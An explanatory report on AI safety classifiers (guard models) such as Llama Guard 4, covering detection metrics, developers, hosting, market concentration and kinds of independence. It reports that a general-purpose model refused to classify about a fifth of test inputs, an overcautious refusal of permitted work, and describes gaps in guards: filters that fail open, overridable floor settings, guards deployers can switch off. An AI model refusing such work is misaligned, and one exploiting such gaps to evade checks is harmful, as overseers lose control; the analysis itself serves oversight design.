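# Who builds and who hosts AI safety classifiers, and how independent the checks are

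## What a guard model does, and five meanings of independence

An AI safety classifier is software that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. Companies run one alongside a chatbot or other AI product to check what users write, what the product is about to answer, or both. Many of these classifiers are language models. A guard model, or guard for short, is a model that its developer trained or sells for this job.

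The company behind a chatbot can take the main model from one developer and the guard model from another, and rent the computers for both from a third firm. Some suppliers bundle these together. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models that developers use over the internet come with some safety mechanism, such as filters on input and output, while people who build on open models have to find and fit their own. In either case, someone has decided what the filter counts as harmful, and they may or may not have a stake in that decision.

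### One request, start to finish

A hypothetical online pharmacy ran a chatbot in July 2026. Its main model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its guard was Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025. The pharmacy owned no AI hardware, so it called both models through Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models on its own machines and charges by the amount of text. The pharmacy is the deployer, Meta is the guard's developer, and Together AI is the guard's host.

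A customer asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" The pharmacy's software first sends the question to the guard. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the guard writes its verdict as text, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the code of the category that the text violates. This question is harmless, so the verdict should be "safe", and the software then passes the question to DeepSeek's model, which drafts an answer. The software sends the draft to the guard for a second verdict. If the draft is also "safe", the customer sees it. If it is "unsafe", the software withholds it and shows a stock refusal, or does whatever else the pharmacy programmed. The guard only returns verdicts, and the pharmacy's software does any blocking.

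A deployer may check only inputs or only outputs. An input check blocks a bad request before the main model processes it. An output check blocks the main model's answer only if the answer itself breaks the rules, so a customer who asks a bad question can still get an acceptable answer. In some internal tests, Meta found that input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, and also led to more refusals overall.

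The pharmacy could have used a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, instead of a specialised guard, to check whether each message was harmful. Both kinds of model are called supervisors, and a general-purpose model in this role is a generalist supervisor. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 supervisors from 17 developers. In ordinary content moderation, the best specialised and generalist supervisors detected harmful content about equally well, but the typical specialised guard was about five times as fast.

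People buy supervisors for three jobs: content moderation, jailbreak detection and prompt-injection detection. Content moderation means deciding whether a text is harmful according to a list of categories. Jailbreak detection looks for a harmful request that a user has hidden in a role-play, a cipher or a mass of innocent text to get past the main model's own training. Prompt-injection detection looks for text that tries to give the main model new instructions, often from inside a document or web page that the product reads. Llama Guard 4 does content moderation. Meta warns that jailbreaks and prompt injections may get past it, and refers users to a separate model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect them.

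The jobs overlap, but a correct verdict for one can be wrong for the other. If someone puts the ibuprofen question inside a jailbreak wrapper, Waibl and colleagues count it as harmless because they measure harmful intent. A security team that wants to catch the wrapper would count it as an attack.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 messages reach a guard and 100 of them are harmful. The guard flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is 80/100, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is 45/900, or 5%. It raised 125 flags in all and 80 of them were right, so its precision is 64%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

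F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks that Waibl and colleagues gave it, the highest rate of any system they tried. It also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the same test.

F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common harmful messages are. If the guard from the example receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its error rates stay the same, it still catches 80 but now raises 495 false alarms. Precision falls to about 14% and F1 to about 0.24. An F1 score from a test set full of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often a guard will wrongly flag messages from a pharmacy's customers, nearly all of whom mean well.

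### Who shapes the verdict

When the guard returned "safe" to the pharmacy, several organisations had already had a hand in that word.

The first influence on a guard is its base model, the general-purpose model the developer adapted to make it. Meta made its guard from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers each contain one shared sub-network and sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the specialised ones and, without further general training, fine-tuned the remaining 12 billion parameters to classify text and images. If Scout's training covered a language or subject poorly, the guard probably handles it poorly too, and Meta lists this among the guard's limitations.

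A guard model also depends on its labeled examples, which people or programs have marked as safe or unsafe. Meta reused the training data from two earlier Llama Guards and added examples in several languages, some from human annotators and some translated from English. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never sees the written policy and has to infer it from the labeled examples. The classifier therefore learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Llama Guard is a partial exception. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a template that puts the list of categories into every call to the previous version. The model still had to learn the boundary between each category and permitted content mostly from training.

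OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a policy that the deployer writes and sends with each text, so the deployer can change the policy without retraining the model. This gives much of the decision back to the deployer. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and use a lot of computing power.

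Meta took its harm taxonomy, the list of what counts as harmful, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and added a category for the abuse of code-running tools. One MLCommons category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a correct and useful answer about ibuprofen could come back to a pharmacy as "unsafe". The pharmacy can program its software to ignore that category's code, but the category also covers answers that call a dangerous activity or object safe, which a pharmacy would want to catch.

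The weights are the model's trained parameters, and Meta lets anyone who accepts its licence download them royalty-free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. If a user breaks the licence terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Otherwise, the downloaded copy stays unchanged. François and colleagues count this as a safety benefit of open tools, because developers with full control over them face less risk from unexpected model updates. The pharmacy lacked this protection because it had no copy of the model.

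It depended on the host instead. Together AI's model retirement policy, *Deprecations*, lets the company redirect calls to an upgraded version after three days' notice if the new model belongs to the same line and behaves much like the old one. None of the redirects listed there involves a guard. Three days would be uncomfortably short notice for replacing one, though, because even a small shift in a guard's verdicts changes what customers can ask.

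A threshold sets how sure the guard must be before it flags something. Its effect is visible in Qwen3Guard, a guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a middle verdict, "Controversial". The larger Qwen3Guard that Waibl and colleagues tested caught 94.9% of harmful requests when they counted that verdict as harmful, and 82.3% when they counted it as harmless. Llama Guard 4 answers "safe" or "unsafe", and a deployer who reads only that word has accepted the default threshold, perhaps without knowing that there was one.

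Last, somebody chose this guard based on a test. On Meta's in-house English test of output filtering, Llama Guard 4 had a detection rate of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 score of 61%. Waibl and colleagues also tested it on outputs and got 82.3% detection and 2.7% false positives. They had left borderline requests out of their data, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A buyer would form a rather different opinion of the product depending on which results they saw. Meta publishes no comparison with rival guards, saying that their developers trained them on different policies.

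### Five meanings of independence

With so many hands involved, calling a guard "independent" is ambiguous. It can mean at least five things.

- Organisational independence: the guard's developer is not the developer of the model it checks.
- Financial independence: the supplier of the guard does not profit from a lenient verdict.
- Statistical independence: the guard errs on different items from the main model, or from a second guard beside it.
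- Operational independence: the guard keeps working when the main model's host fails or withdraws its service.
- Evaluative independence: someone without a stake in the result has tested the guard.

The pharmacy's guard had organisational independence because Meta built the guard and DeepSeek built the main model. If the pharmacy had opened earlier and used Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which Together AI sold until February 2026, the same guard would have lacked that independence. Organisational independence depends on both models, so a company can lose it by changing only the main model.

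With Scout as the main model, statistical independence would also have been doubtful, because the guard is a cut-down version of Scout and a gap in what Scout learned could let the same harmful request past both. Using DeepSeek's model instead removes that overlap, but separate companies can train on much the same public data. Only measurement can show whether their models make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce.

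Financial independence is less clear. Meta charged no royalty for the guard and did not sell DeepSeek's model, so it earned nothing here from a lenient verdict. Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, however, lists the guard at $0.20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the company also charged for the main model. A question that the guard stops never reaches the main model, so the host earned a little more whenever the guard let one through, though I would not give this much weight.

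The sums per message are tiny, and Together AI was running Meta's weights, not a guard it had tuned itself. The worry would be more serious if the same firm tuned the guard and billed for the answers.

The two models lacked operational independence because Together AI hosted both. It withdrew Llama Guard 4 from its pay-per-use service on 25 August 2026 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro two days later. The company's policy is to give two or three weeks' notice of withdrawals. Customers could still rent a machine by the minute to run the DeepSeek model, but they had to reserve one by the month to run Llama Guard 4. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* says that support staff can rarely restore a withdrawn model for one customer, and that a replacement may behave differently.

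Because the guard's weights are open, the pharmacy could move it to another host or run it itself. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists the same guard at $0.18 per million tokens, and the model fits on a single graphics processor. Until someone makes the switch, the pharmacy must either release answers unchecked or shut the chatbot down. If the pharmacy had placed the guard with a second host from the start, a failure at Together AI would have taken down the main model but left the guard available to check a substitute.

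Llama Guard 4 has evaluative independence now that Waibl and colleagues have tested it. None of the three works for a guard vendor, they declare no competing interests, and their project received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The guard ranked 20th of 24 systems by detection rate, catching 70.4% of harmful requests with a 2.0% false positive rate. Part of the shortfall may come from a mismatch between the test's list of harms and Meta's, since the guard caught only half of the requests under "harmful manipulation", a category that Meta's list lacks. But it also caught only 42% of the hate speech requests, and hate speech is on both lists.

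## Who develops the guard models

Waibl and colleagues tested supervisors from 17 developers, including Meta. They know of no more comprehensive published head-to-head comparison, so their list of 33 systems can serve as a rough census of who makes supervisors.

Seven large developers of general-purpose models made 22 of the 33 guard models. OpenAI made eight; Anthropic, Meta and Mistral made three each; Google and Alibaba's Qwen team made two each; and xAI made one. Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA made one each. Universities and a non-profit institute made six, and the startups Lakera and Protect AI made the last two. Larger security companies agreed to buy both startups in 2025.

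The list identifies several makers of the academic guards only by an account name on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models. The account "ToxicityPrompts" published two guards called PolyGuard, made by a group led from Carnegie Mellon University. "Rakancorle1" published ThinkGuard, from the University of California, Davis, and "leolee99" published PIGuard, from Washington University in St. Louis. SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven made X-Guard. The non-profit developer, the Allen Institute for AI, made WildGuard.

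How far the large developers lead depends on whether generalist models count as supervisors. Of the 33 supervisors, 14 are generalists, all from five of the seven large developers. The other 19 are specialised guards, and the seven large developers made only eight of them. A deployer who wants a specialised guard can choose among 14 developers, ten of which are not among the seven.

### How concentrated the field is

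Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index for short, to measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, which gives extra weight to the biggest suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100.

Squaring each developer's percentage share of the 33 supervisors and adding the squares gives about 1,038. OpenAI made eight of the supervisors, or 24.2%, which contributes about 588. The three developers with three systems have 9.1% each and add about 83 apiece. The three with two systems add about 37 apiece, and the ten with one system add about 9 apiece. The same calculation done separately for each of the two kinds of supervisor gives very different results.

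| Supervisors counted | Developers | Largest developer | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 17 | OpenAI, 24% | 1,038 |
| 19 specialised guards | 14 | Meta, 16% | 859 |
| 14 generalists | 5 | OpenAI, 43% | 2,857 |

Under the December 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated when its concentration index exceeds 1,800. The Justice Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. The specialised guards fall below the moderate range, and the generalists are far above 1,800.

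The generalist figure is not very reliable, though, because it mostly reflects the testers' decision to include five developers, which would score 2,000 even if they were all the same size. Any capable general-purpose model could do the same job, but the list has none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example. OpenAI's share is large partly because four of its six generalists are GPT-5 series models counted as separate systems.

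A more basic problem is that all three figures count tested systems, while the merger guidelines deal with market shares. If one of the 14 developers of specialised guards handled half of all the text that such guards check, and the other 13 split the rest equally, the index would be about 2,690 instead of 859, even though the same guards were on offer. The list does not rule this out, and Microsoft's single listed guard may well check more text than all six academic guards together.

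Public signals of use are poor substitutes for market shares. Hugging Face download counts would be a better measure than a count of products, but a company can download a guard once and run it on millions of messages, while an automated test may download the same files every night. The counts also omit Microsoft's and Lakera's guards, because neither company publishes its guard as an open model. Likes are even weaker evidence. Meta's page for Llama Guard 4 had 100 likes in June 2026, which is few for such a prominent product, but likes don't measure use.

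### The same count in other samples

Three other comparisons help check whether Waibl and colleagues picked an unusual set. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) covers 14 open guards, tested at the AI company Domyn. Eleven are language models like Llama Guard 4, and the other three are much smaller classifiers that only output a label. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards and is unrelated to Carnegie Mellon's PolyGuard models. The most recent comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), tested 18.

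| Specialised guards by developer | Waibl and colleagues | Harsh and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
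| Others | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **11** | **19** | **18** |
| **Concentration index** | **859** | **909** | **1,357** | **1,543** |

Five developers appear in all four lists: Meta, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute. All four lists fall below 1,800, so the finding that many organisations make specialised guards does not depend on one sample.

The two higher scores come mostly from old versions of Llama Guard. Kang et al. and Wu et al. each tested five models from that series, including the first. If each developer counted once, the index for the ten developers in Kang et al. would be 1,000, the lowest possible score for ten. The figure for Wu et al. treats each of the nine guard families as having a separate developer, so it is a minimum and could be higher if one organisation made two of them.

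All four lists probably overstate the role of open guards, because researchers can download and test these models without asking anyone. Of the 19 specialised guards in Waibl and colleagues' list, 16 are open, and Harsh and colleagues included only open ones. Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, sells a guard to its customers but appears in only one of the four lists.

### What each group makes, and why

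Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI each publish a guard model made from one of their own general-purpose models. Google's ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller one covers only four categories of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and covers ten categories. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard for download and also runs a free moderation service.

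These companies earn little or nothing directly from such guards, so they probably build them to make their main models easier to adopt. Meta's documents fit this reading. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to support the text and image abilities of Llama 4, and built the guard into its own moderation service. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes the companion detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections as an update to support the Llama 4 line, though the detector also works with Llama 3.

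Training a model as a guard makes a practical difference. Waibl and colleagues had two OpenAI models of the same size classify the same 1,400 inputs. The general-purpose gpt-oss-20b returned no usable verdict on 19.7% of them, mostly because it refused to process the text. The guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, returned no usable verdict on 0.6%. The researchers consider a supervisor that declines a fifth of its traffic unusable, however accurate it is on the rest.

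Anthropic, Mistral and xAI appear in the census only with general-purpose models. The census leaves out Anthropic's main work on guards, its Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from a written set of principles and runs around its own models. Waibl and colleagues excluded these classifiers because other companies cannot buy them separately. Any count of guards on the open market therefore understates how much guarding the large model developers do.

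Some of this hidden guarding showed up in the test. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the 1,400 inputs, Anthropic's classifiers cut off the reply about 54 times per run. Google's filters blocked Gemini 2.5 Flash about 56 times, and OpenAI's blocked GPT-5.2 about 31 times. The researchers counted each block as a verdict of "harmful", which seems fair, since the provider had judged the content. But a deployer who uses a general-purpose model as a supervisor may get some verdicts from the provider's filters, which the deployer did not choose and cannot inspect.

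Microsoft and Amazon sell guards as part of their cloud services. Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails normally run on the seller's machines, and neither company publishes the model behind its guard. Kang and colleagues note that many such services return a decision without a confidence score, so the customer has less information when a decision looks wrong.

Microsoft charges by the text record rather than the token. Waibl and colleagues estimate the price at about $3 per million tokens for full-length records, and more for short messages. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4, a far more capable model. Customers who already run their product on Azure may be paying for convenience.

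IBM and NVIDIA publish their guards for download. IBM's Granite Guardian accepts custom categories, and in Kang and colleagues' test it did consistently well on workplace, finance and education rules. They suggest that IBM trained it for regulated businesses, which would fit the company's customers. NVIDIA's current guard, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard, has 23 categories. The company's earlier Aegis guards came in "permissive" and "defensive" versions, so deployers could choose how strict to be. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI products run on and presumably gains from anything that helps companies deploy them.

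University groups mostly build guards to test ideas. ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner reason about a text before classifying it. DynaGuard works with changing categories, and DuoGuard has half a billion parameters, one twenty-fourth as many as Llama Guard 4. These groups mainly produce papers and have no customers waiting for the next version, so deployers can't count on one. Startups do have customers. Lakera sells access to its detector, and Protect AI offers a software kit called LLM Guard. Neither company has a large general-purpose model whose reputation its guard could protect or damage.

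Different developers set different rules for their guards. Seven of the eleven language-model guards that Harsh and colleagues tested have a fixed number of harm categories, ranging from four in ShieldGemma to 23 in NVIDIA's guard, and no two have the same number. When two of these guards disagree about a message, both may be applying their developers' rules correctly.

### The models underneath

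Most guard developers adapt an existing base model, and counting by base model narrows the field considerably.

Harsh and colleagues cite a separate source for each of their eleven language-model guards, and each source appears to come from a different team. Eleven teams with one guard each score 909 on the concentration index. Grouped by base model, the guards look like this:

| Base-model family | Guards |
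|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, GuardReasoner |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard, DynaGuard, DuoGuard |
| Mistral | WildGuard |
| InternLM | MD-Judge |
| Granite (IBM) | Granite Guardian |
| Gemma (Google) | ShieldGemma |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-safeguard |

Two families have three guards each and five have one each, so the index is (9 + 9 + 5) / 121 × 10,000, or about 1,901. By the merger guidelines' standard, the field has gone from unconcentrated to highly concentrated, though it is only just above the cutoff of 1,800. Without GuardReasoner, the index would be exactly 1,800.

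With so few guards, the direction of the change matters more than whether the score crosses the threshold. The score also rises in Waibl and colleagues' list, where the base model of ten of the 19 specialised guards is clear from the guard's name or from Harsh and colleagues' table. Those ten score 1,400 when grouped by developer and 2,000 when grouped by base-model family, partly because the Carnegie Mellon group built one PolyGuard on a Qwen model and the other on a Mistral model. Even the three small classifiers that Harsh and colleagues tested are built on older language models from Google and Meta.

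The guard makers that used their own base models are Meta, Alibaba, IBM, Google and OpenAI, all large companies. The guards from NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, along with GuardReasoner, DynaGuard and DuoGuard, are built on other organisations' base models. Organisations outside the large model developers make many of the guards, but largely from the large developers' models.

This kind of concentration gives the base model's developer less power than a market share would. Meta cannot raise the price of a Llama model that a guard maker has already downloaded for free, and the guard maker can choose another base next time. But guard makers still take on the base model's gaps in language and knowledge, and its licence terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 4 to begin its name with "Llama" and to display "Built with Llama". It also ends the licence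 of anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. NVIDIA's guard, which uses the older Llama 3.1, also has Llama in its name.

A deployer can easily miss which base model a guard is built on. If the pharmacy had replaced Llama Guard 4 with NVIDIA's guard to rely less on Meta, a Llama model would still have been checking its messages. A company that put DynaGuard in front of a Qwen chatbot would have a guard from an outside team, but the guard and the chatbot would both be Qwen models.

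### Llama Guard's history and current status

Meta's Llama Guard came early, and researchers still use it as a point of comparison. Waibl and colleagues call the first version, from 2023, the standard example of its generation. That version had 7 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 2 had 8 billion. Llama Guard 3 came in three main versions: one with 8 billion parameters for text, one with 11 billion that could also read images, and a small one with 1 billion.

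In November 2024, Meta researchers compressed the small, 1-billion-parameter version to 440 megabytes, about a seventh its previous size, and ran it on the processor of an ordinary Android phone. It began answering within two and a half seconds. A guard that runs on the user's phone needs no host. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still recommends the 1-billion-parameter version for such uses, even though a newer generation exists.

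Meta (2025) announced Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. It merged the separate text and image guards into one model and could check several images in one prompt. When Wu and colleagues tested the guards on prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, with an F1 score of 66.5% against 73.1%. Kang and colleagues found that newer guards in the same series covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones.

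Meta has since turned its attention to other models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the company switched to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, then partly returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer.

Deployers can still get Llama Guard 4 and its instructions, and Meta's developer website still listed the model in August 2026. The same documentation includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta still labels a "New Updated Model" though it dates from 2025. Sixteen months after the release of Llama Guard 4, the site's menu showed no later guard, and the site gave no sign that Meta was working on one. This is a long gap, given that Meta released four generations between 2023 and April 2025.

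Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) strongly recommends that developers deploy the model with additional guardrails. It describes safety tests of systems that filtered both prompts and answers, but does not name the filters. The files that Meta released with Muse Glimmer include compressed versions of the model, a component for reading images and a small model that speeds up text generation, but no guard. Anyone who builds a product on Muse Glimmer and wants to follow Meta's advice has to choose another developer's guard or use one that Meta designed for its previous family of models.

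## Who hosts the guard models

A deployer that has picked a guard still needs a computer to run it on. The company that owns the computer handles every message the guard checks. That company can often also change the guard or stop offering it.

### The hosts in one large test

Waibl and colleagues list the company that served each of their 33 supervisors. Developers served 15 themselves. Together AI served three, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, served one. The researchers ran the other 14 on computers with AI chips that they rented from RunPod.

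| Host | Generalists | Specialised guards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Together AI | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenRouter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RunPod | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **14** | **19** | **33** |

Developers hosted nearly all the general-purpose models themselves, and the two exceptions were open models from OpenAI. Among the specialised guards, only OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard were hosted by their developers. None of the three is open, so nobody else could have hosted them.

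If each host counts as a supplier, the concentration index is 2,323, well into the highly concentrated range, and RunPod contributes 1,800 of that. But RunPod's share reflects the researchers' choice of equipment rather than a market. To compare the guards' speed, they ran the open guards on the same type of chip, an NVIDIA H100, and gave each guard one message at a time. Any other company that rents out H100s could have hosted them. Without the RunPod systems, the remaining nine hosts have an index of 1,579.

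OpenRouter has a single entry in the list, but it passes each request on to a company that runs the model. The list therefore does not show whose machines produced gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts.

The host can make a small difference to those verdicts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran one guard, Google's open model Gemma 4 26B, both as a service managed by a cloud platform and as a copy they deployed themselves on the same platform. The two versions agreed on 98% of verdicts.

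At 10,000 checks a day, 2% disagreement would mean about 200 different verdicts daily. This was one comparison of one model, though, and some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs of the managed version. A deployer who has tuned a product around a guard's borderline verdicts should still retest after changing hosts.

### Four ways to run a guard

Deployers can choose among four arrangements, which differ in who controls the guard and in what happens if the host drops it.

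| Arrangement | Examples | Who can change the guard | If the host drops the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | OpenAI's moderation service, Lakera Guard | The developer | The deployer needs a different guard |
| A filter bundled with a cloud | Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor | The cloud company, though the deployer can adjust settings | The deployer needs a different guard |
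| A third-party inference company | Together AI or DeepInfra running Llama Guard 4 | The host, which picks the version and the software that runs it | The deployer can take the same guard to another host |
| Self-hosting | A deployer running Qwen3Guard on a rented machine | The deployer | The deployer can rent another machine |

A developer that serves its own guard can replace the model behind the interface without anyone else's approval. Waibl and colleagues accessed OpenAI's moderation service as "omni-moderation-latest", which points to whatever version OpenAI currently runs. Most of the general-purpose models in the test had dated names, such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A dated name keeps a deployer on one version until the developer retires it, which suits a deployer who needs consistent verdicts.

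If the developer ends a closed service, the deployer can't run the model elsewhere because it doesn't have the weights. Google has announced that it will end Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, after 2026. Websites that rely on it will have to adopt another classifier and choose new thresholds.

With a bundled filter, the cloud company picks the classifiers and the deployer adjusts the settings. On Azure, Microsoft passes both the prompt and the answer through classifiers that run on Azure AI Content Safety. They detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft blocks text rated medium or high by default, but a deployer can create a custom filter with other thresholds.

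Deployers who rely on those four categories may have less protection than they expect. When Waibl and colleagues sent their harmful requests to Azure AI Content Safety, it caught 93% of those about sexual content and 90% of those about self-harm, but only 13% of those that violated someone's privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. These figures come from a single run, but the gap is unsurprising because Microsoft's four categories include neither privacy nor cyberattacks. Microsoft also sells optional classifiers for jailbreaks and for copyrighted text and code.

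Google's filter, Model Armor, has settings that an administrator could easily misread. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes "floor settings" as the minimum protection for all of a project's calls to Gemini, Google's main model. A programmer can override the floor by naming a different template in a request, so it works more like a default than a minimum. The command that connects Model Armor to Gemini also starts the filter in a mode that only records violations, and someone has to turn on blocking separately.

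A third-party inference company has less power over its customers when the guard is open, since they can move it to another host, as the pharmacy could when Together AI withdrew Llama Guard 4. But the withdrawal makes research harder to repeat. Waibl and colleagues had tested the guard through Together AI's service, and anyone who repeats the test on another host will find it hard to tell whether a small difference in results comes from the guard or the host.

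A deployer that hosts its own guard decides when to update it and does not have to send customers' messages to another AI company. It can also weaken the guard or switch it off without telling anyone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing AI systems while they are in use. It finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them but are ready only if the deployer cooperates.

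Regulators have a reason to care who hosts guard models. Ansari cites earlier proposals that companies selling computing power should keep records and enforce rules on regulators' behalf. A platform's own filter can also stay in place after a customer has retrained the main model and removed its built-in safeguards. When deployers host the models themselves, regulators lose that point of control and would have to deal with each deployer separately.

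### One company's model on another company's cloud

The big cloud companies sell models from many developers but do not always run the safety filters themselves. On Azure, whether Microsoft runs the filter depends on the model.

If a deployer buys an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft supplies and runs the filter, so the guard comes from a different company than the main model. Microsoft applies its default safety policies to all OpenAI models there except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Deployers can change the thresholds, but only "managed customers" may apply for full control of the filter, and Microsoft has closed that status to new customers.

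Azure also sells models from other developers through pay-per-use connections. Microsoft filters many of these too, but lets the deployer switch the filter off for any single connection, at the start or later. Microsoft may also bill separately for the filtering, so a deployer could save money by turning it off.

Customers can use Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for buying and running AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Azure hardware. Anthropic's own safety systems flag content, which Anthropic keeps for review. Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's documentation for questions about how the service screens for harmful content.

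Accounts differ on whether flagged text stays on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that it can leave when Anthropic reviews it, while Anthropic says that flagged content from the Azure-hosted version stays in storage on Azure. Either way, Anthropic can review messages that the deployer's customers sent to a product on Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ quotes one anonymous practitioner who says that a large Dutch bank forbids the use of Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

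A company that moves its Azure chatbot from a GPT model to Claude may therefore change its guard unintentionally. Microsoft checks the GPT model, which OpenAI built, but Anthropic checks its own model, so the move ends the guard's organisational independence. The company would have to add its own guard to restore it.

On Google Cloud, Model Armor connects directly to Gemini. For other traffic, Google Cloud describes other routes, such as a load balancer (a component that distributes network requests) with Model Armor attached. A deployer who rents Claude on Google Cloud would need to use one of those routes or call Model Armor from its own software. On Amazon Bedrock, attaching a guardrail is up to the customer, whether the model comes from Amazon or another developer.

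Google Cloud applies no separate check to Gemini if the deployer has not set up a template, floor settings or any of the platform's safety filters. The model's own training is then the only safeguard against a harmful answer.

### When the filter stops working

A guard will sometimes be unavailable, and the system around it must then either hold back unchecked messages (failing closed) or let them through (failing open).

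Google's direct connection fails open, meaning that Google Cloud skips the check and continues with the request if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or does not operate in the region. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and answers.

Google Cloud handles setup mistakes more strictly. In blocking mode, it reports an error if the deployer has used up its quota or lacks a permission. A request also fails if it names a template that does not exist in the region handling it. A deployer is therefore likely to notice a badly configured filter but could easily miss a broken one, especially since customers see Model Armor's results only after they turn on a separate logging service.

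Azure appears, at least sometimes, to return answers that its filter failed to check. Microsoft advises developers to look for errors in the filter's results, which would be pointless if Azure always withheld such answers. An application that ignores those results could therefore show customers unchecked text.

Failing open, which means letting answers through unchecked when the filter is down, is reasonable for many products. A filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An online pharmacy would probably rather have its chatbot give unchecked answers about ibuprofen for those 43 minutes than stop answering. But a company whose main model could give dangerous help with biology should have the model stop answering until the filter is working again.

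Deployers can make that choice themselves if they call the guard from their own software, because their code then waits for the verdict and controls what happens if none arrives. Google lets customers call Model Armor directly, and recommends doing so for documents, which the built-in connection cannot screen. Calling the guard directly takes more work than turning it on in a cloud console, and small deployers are the least likely to do it.

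### What self-hosting costs

A rented chip costs the same per hour whether it checks one message or thousands, so the cost per message depends heavily on how many messages the guard can process together (batching).

Waibl and colleagues compared the cost of running ten open guards in two setups. In the first, each guard received one message at a time on an H100 that cost $2.39 an hour. In the second, the guards ran on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, at $1.50 an hour and in batches of up to 512 messages. The cost of one pass through the test data was lower in the second setup by a median factor of 26. The A100 is cheaper by a factor of 1.59 but also slower, and the researchers could not exactly separate the effect of changing chips from that of batching.

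The saving varied widely between guards. These are the costs of checking the 1,400 input prompts:

| Guard | One at a time, H100 | In batches, A100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | $0.18 | $0.0011 | 158 times |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | $0.15 | $0.0024 | 62 times |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | $0.18 | $0.0060 | 30 times |
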